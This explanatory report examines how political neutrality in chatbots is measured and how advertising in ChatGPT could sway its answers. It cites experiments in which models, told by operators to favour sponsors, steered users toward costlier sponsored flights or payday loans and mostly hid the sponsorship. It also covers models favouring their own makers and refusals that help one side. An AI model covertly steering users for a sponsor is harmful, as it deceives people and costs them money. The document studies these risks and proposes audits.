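In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed about 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 questions and asked whether each answer favoured Democrats, Republicans or neither. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats saw this too, though less strongly than Republicans. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

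Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) give each answer an OvertonScore, the share of significant viewpoints on a question that people find represented in the answer. An answer that covered three of five viewpoints would score 0.6. In their study of about 1,200 Americans, eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Stray and colleagues point out that adding a viewpoint can only raise this score, even though it may annoy one side or make the answer too long to read.

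AI companies have their own tests. The scores below are from 2025, when each company described its method publicly.

| Company | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model grades answers to about 500 questions, each topic phrased from five political angles, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving personal opinions, covering one side and refusing | GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of it |
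| Anthropic | A model compares answers to 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as essays for each party's health policy | Even-handed in 94% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 |
| Meta | Counts refusals and strongly slanted answers on debated topics | Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions, down from 7%, and leaned strongly about as often as Grok |

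These figures are not comparable. OpenAI's 0.01% is the share of all ChatGPT traffic that shows bias, and most of that traffic has nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's percentages come from requests designed to expose unequal treatment.

In the minimum wage example, whether an answer counts as neutral depends heavily on the test. Suppose the chatbot replies only that this is a question for voters and that it would rather not take a side.

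| Test | Likely verdict on the refusal |
|---|---|
| Perceived slant | Passes, because it favours neither party |
| OvertonScore | Fails, because it represents no viewpoint |
| Maximum equal approval | Fails, because both sides prefer other answers |
| OpenAI's test | Fails, because it counts an unwarranted refusal as a fault |
| Anthropic's test | Passes for even-handedness if the chatbot treats the opposite request the same way, but adds to its refusal rate |

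The same divergence appears in real data. Grok's ordinary answers were the most neutral of the five models' by the average gap between the sides, but the least neutral by the share of issues on the frontier.

### False balance

Maximum equal approval is much less suitable for questions of fact. Suppose one group falsely believes that the measles vaccine causes autism, and another knows it does not. An accurate answer might get approval of 0.30 from the first group and 0.90 from the second. An answer that treats the question as open might get 0.60 from both. Neither answer gets more approval from both groups, so the rule would select the misleading one, which they approve of equally.

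Journalists have made this mistake without using a formula. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles about global warming that leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it, although the scientific evidence strongly favoured the first. By following a professional norm of fairness, the reporters gave readers a false impression of how divided scientists were.

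Stray and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiment by asking only about policies. They would ask whether people favour a carbon tax, for example, but not whether the climate is changing. They also suggest that their standard might favour the truth, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. That is plausible when the better-informed side notices the error and both sides care about accuracy, but the experiment did not test it. In the vaccine example, the second group's objection already lowers its approval from 0.90 to 0.60 without changing the result.

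One could use approval only for the part of a question that depends on values. On the minimum wage, a chatbot would report the evidence on jobs and prices as accurately as possible, then present both sides' views on how to weigh those effects. The operator would still have to decide where evidence ends and values begin, which the parties often dispute too. The executive order has the same difficulty because it requires both truth and neutrality but does not specify which should prevail when one party sees an accurate answer as partisan.

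Some participants complained about balance even on questions of value. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying there were not two sides to consider because voucher supporters were wrong. People who regard a policy as a grave injustice may see a fair account of the other side as a fault, however accurate it is.

### Who counts as a side

The researchers used one survey question per issue to divide participants into two sides. On abortion, one side would allow it in all or most cases and the other would forbid it in all or most cases. Someone who cares mainly about a time limit has to be put on one of these sides, and an answer can get high approval from both without mentioning time limits. American politics also does not always divide into left and right, since participants' views on labour unions and the death penalty had little connection with their positions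 on the main liberal-conservative divide.

Stray and colleagues discuss a method for finding the sides of an issue from the distribution of opinion. If an operator wants k positions to represent n people, the method guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people who hold similar views. With 1,000 people and four positions, a like-minded group of 250 would be guaranteed representation, but a group of 100 would not. The method represents people in proportion to their numbers, regardless of how good their arguments are. In a society where few people opposed slavery, it would not have guaranteed representation to abolitionists.

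However, once a group counts as a side, the formula gives it the same weight as a much larger group. If 90% of people favour a policy and 10% oppose it, each opponent has nine times as much influence on the choice of answer as each supporter. Stray and colleagues defend this equal weighting partly because minorities often have less power. They acknowledge the criticism that treating unequal groups alike can preserve an unjust status quo, but argue that the groups will often disagree about which is weaker.

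The survey counts only the views of the people who took it. Its 20 issues included mass deportation and child labour, but the ratings came from an online panel in the United States that included no children and probably few people at risk of deportation. A chatbot tuned to please both sides of the panel could still treat these groups unfairly. Extending the survey to other countries would add more views, but somebody would have to decide whether Mexicans count as a side in a question about American immigration.

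### Refusing to answer

A company that cannot satisfy everyone may prefer its chatbot to refuse to answer. Fisher and colleagues accept refusal as one approximation of neutrality, and it avoids misrepresenting anyone's views. But refusing can also help one side. If a chatbot refuses every question about a ballot measure, voters may rely more on advertising, which helps the campaign with more money. When DeepSeek refuses questions about Chinese politics, it helps the Chinese government, which would rather people did not discuss the subject.

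Paired requests can detect the crudest kind of unequal refusal, in which a chatbot will write a speech for one candidate but not for the other. They cannot show whether refusing both requests affects the candidates equally. To learn that, an auditor would also need to study where users went for information instead.

### Who does the grading

OpenAI and Anthropic both used their own models as graders in the tests they published. A model that shares its maker's blind spots could give slanted answers and then miss the slant when grading them. Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests as proprietary, vague about terms such as "bias", and limited to the American left and right. The charge of being proprietary is less fair to Anthropic, which released its test questions and grading instructions so that others could run them with a different grader. Anthropic's models did not come first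 in its test.

The budget office's guidance still allows agencies to rely on bias tests that vendors run themselves. A vendor with a contract at stake has reason to choose a test on which its model does well, and the tests differ enough to give it plenty of choice.

GSA's clause lets the government assess models for bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend those it objects to. This gives the examiner a stake in the results, because an agency led by one party's appointees would judge whether answers about that party are neutral. A policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the final wording leaves less opportunity for political misuse than the drafts did, but that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

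Testing by outsiders avoids the most direct conflicts of interest, although a Google research grant helped pay for the study by Stray and colleagues, which included Google's Gemini. They have published their questions, answers and ratings, so another team can check the calculations or recruit its own participants. But developers can also train their models on the 200 published questions, which could raise a model's score without making it more balanced on anything else. A buyer would therefore need new questions, and new people to rate the answers, for each model it considered.

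## Advertising in ChatGPT and the promise of independent answers

Advertising, like government contracts, gives AI companies a financial reason to adjust their chatbots' answers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. A few weeks earlier, it had set out its principles for them in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Under the heading "answer independence", it promised that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

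### How an ad reaches the user

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads appear on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month, but not on the more expensive plans. Each ad is labeled and appears below an answer, and OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. The company does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or place them near conversations about health or politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day and fewer tools.

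The advertising system uses the current conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, along with the text of each ad and hints from advertisers about relevant topics. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory of the user and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but not the conversations.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) outlines how the system chooses an ad:

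1. It turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, and looks for ads that might match.
2. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Other software checks the candidates' relevance, the advertisers' budgets and OpenAI's policies.
4. An auction picks the ad and sets the price.
5. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

These services, models and code are separate from the ones that write the answer. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In a common version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose one shoe shop bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The second shop wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays the lowest price that would have matched its rival's score, $2.50 (2.0 ÷ 0.8). In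 February, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company put the most relevant ad first. It now also considers bids.

The business has grown quickly, and by 31 August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. In most campaigns, advertisers paid by the click or aimed for outcomes such as purchases (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). In October, OpenAI announced that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform and that the platform would be available in 89 countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). OpenAI expects $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026).

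Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their published policies. Google sells ads above, below and, in some markets, inside its AI Overviews, and Microsoft sells them in Copilot's search answers. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of ads and unsolicited product placements. Fortune (2026) reported that Google said in January it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. The operator of an ad-free chatbot still wants to sell subscriptions, so Anthropic's pledge removes one conflict of interest but not all of them.

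### What the promise excludes

Separating the advertising system from the one that writes answers can stop advertisers from editing them. But the advertising system still processes each answer, so OpenAI's income partly depends on what ChatGPT writes. An answer that gets someone thinking about new shoes creates a better opportunity for an ad than an answer that their old pair will last another year. Income could affect answers in at least five ways.

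| Route | Example | Does the promise exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct insertion | A shoe company pays for ChatGPT to name its shoes in an answer | Yes |
| Instructions | OpenAI's system prompt tells the model to favour advertisers | Yes |
| Retrieval | ChatGPT looks for products in a catalogue of shops that pay OpenAI a commission | Unclear, because a commission is not an ad |
| Training | OpenAI rewards the model for answers that lead to purchases | Unclear, because OpenAI could count a purchase as a sign that the answer helped |
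| Product decisions | Managers decide which questions bring up shopping results | No |

Retrieval matters because OpenAI has a commercial interest in what people buy even apart from advertising. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* lists e-commerce among the company's sources of revenue.

The training route would be the hardest to detect. If someone asks how to fix a dripping tap, ChatGPT could explain how to replace a washer that costs pennies, or it could recommend a new tap. If OpenAI used purchases as a training signal, the model would recommend the new tap more often, even without naming an advertiser. OpenAI has ruled out one version of this route, optimising for time spent in ChatGPT. It collects data on purchases that follow ads, but the uses it describes are measuring and improving campaigns, not training the chatbot.

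The promise also covers only ChatGPT's own answers. In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents". After clicking a business's ad, people can talk to a chatbot that the business pays for (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). This chatbot could praise its sponsor without breaking the promise, as long as users remember that they are not talking to ChatGPT itself.

Some critics doubt that the separation will last. *How do ChatGPT ads work?*, an unsigned guide, recounts a December 2025 news report about internal mock-ups that gave sponsored content priority in answers. OpenAI denied that the mock-ups reflected its plans. The guide also mentions Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned two days after the ads began and criticised them in the New York Times.

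### Newspapers and early search engines

Newspapers have long made a similar promise by separating their reporters from the staff who sell advertising. OpenAI's separation is stricter in one respect, because editors can see the ads in their own paper, while ChatGPT has no access to an ad unless the user shares it. But journalists can object when the separation is broken. In 1999 the Los Angeles Times published a magazine issue about a new sports arena and secretly split the advertising profits with the arena. Hundreds of its journalists protested when they found out. If OpenAI trained a model to favour purchases, the model would not object, so any protest would have to come from the employees who trained it.

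The wall between advertising and editorial staff at newspapers also didn't stop advertising from influencing which subjects papers covered. Many papers ran large motoring, travel and property sections because advertisers wanted to appear in them. A reporter could criticise any car she liked, but the paper wrote so much about cars partly because of advertising. Advertising could influence OpenAI's decisions about shopping results in the same way.

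Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, applied this concern to search in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), two years before the company began selling ads. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". In their prototype, the top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also warned that subtle bias would be hard to detect, and wanted a transparent search engine in the academic world.

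### Models told to favour a sponsor

Several experiments show what could happen if an operator used the second route, instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to act as travel assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged, but did not order, the models to favour those airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one at little more than half the price.

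Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among newer models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen 3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. In a second test, the user asked to book the cheaper flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model still mentioned the sponsored one and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship.

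| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought up the sponsored flight unasked | Hid the sponsorship when it did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 55% | 91% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 73% | 95% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 11% | 55% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50% | 44% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 79% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 25% | 96% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17% | 23% | 65% |

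Models that rarely made sponsored recommendations did not necessarily disclose the sponsorship when they did. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it 98% of the time and GPT-5.1 failed 89% of the time.

The worst results in tests by Maier and colleagues involved loans. When a user described money troubles and the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The researchers also found that shoppers could defend themselves simply by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut sponsored flight recommendations from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's.

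These figures are sensitive to how disclosure is graded. In an early version of the replication, models appeared to hide sponsorship only 3% of the time, compared with about 96% in the original, because the grading model counted the word "sponsoring" in their private reasoning as disclosure to the user. The experiments also tested models whose instructions mentioned sponsors, while OpenAI says ChatGPT's answers do not take sponsors into account. The results are good evidence that an operator could easily break a promise of independent answers, but they are not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

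### Whether people notice

Users also can't be relied on to catch a biased recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five chatbots. A random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The last column of the table gives the average score.

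| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

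The difference between the search engine and the neutral chatbot was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of the labels. The model's persuasive wording mattered far more than the position of the books. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of answers, since that would exclude the strongest kind of influence in the experiment. It also suggests that labels would be a poor substitute if the company later allowed ads there. In an earlier study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), about half of the participants who were asked about a "sponsored" icon had not noticed it.

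OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT's answers are independent, because people who cannot detect a sponsored recommendation have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

### Models and their makers' products

A chatbot might also favour its own maker, as Google favoured its own shopping service. In word-association tests, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly linked positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preference shifted to that other model. An operator could therefore alter this kind of bias with one line in a system prompt.

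The bias does not show up in every task. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models estimate the chance that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied which AI company the question involved. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimates whether the company was OpenAI or another. Neither study tested product recommendations. A more direct experiment would be to ask several models which chatbot to subscribe to, while varying the identity each model was given.

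### Swapping the advertisers

An auditor can test the promise of independent answers by changing the advertisers and keeping everything else the same, including the model version, instructions, user history, location and search results. For example, the auditor could ask ChatGPT the same questions about running shoes with no advertisers, with brand A advertising, and with its rival B advertising instead. If ChatGPT recommended A more often when A was paying, advertising would have influenced its answers.

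Because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the auditor would need to ask the same question many times. Suppose ChatGPT normally recommends brand A in 30% of its answers to a question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35% at the 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 1,400 answers collected while A was advertising and 1,400 while it was not. Detecting a rise to 32% would require about 8,400 of each.

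OpenAI could test today whether advertisers affect ChatGPT's answers. An outside auditor would need a fixed version of the model, records of its instructions and search results, and test accounts on which OpenAI could switch individual advertisers on and off. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would not be enough, since the plans differ in more than their ads. Comparing free accounts with and without ads would have a similar problem, because the ad-free option removes some tools.

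Researchers could run a weaker version without OpenAI's help by working with a company that already advertises in ChatGPT. A daily coin toss would decide whether the company's campaign ran, and the researchers would ask the same questions each day from free accounts in the same city. Over several months, the random assignment would even out most other changes to ChatGPT. But OpenAI does not guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation, and rivals' ads would still be running. The test would also miss any lasting advantage a brand had gained from past advertising.

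Even the full test would detect only influence that depends on who is advertising at the time. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to encourage purchases, it would recommend replacing the dripping tap whether or not anyone was advertising taps. To detect this influence, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the model, one with purchase data and one without, and compare their answers. An auditor who could not arrange this could still inspect the training data and objective. The best evidence about how managers chose which questions bring up shopping results would be internal documents that show whether they had seen revenue forecasts at the time.
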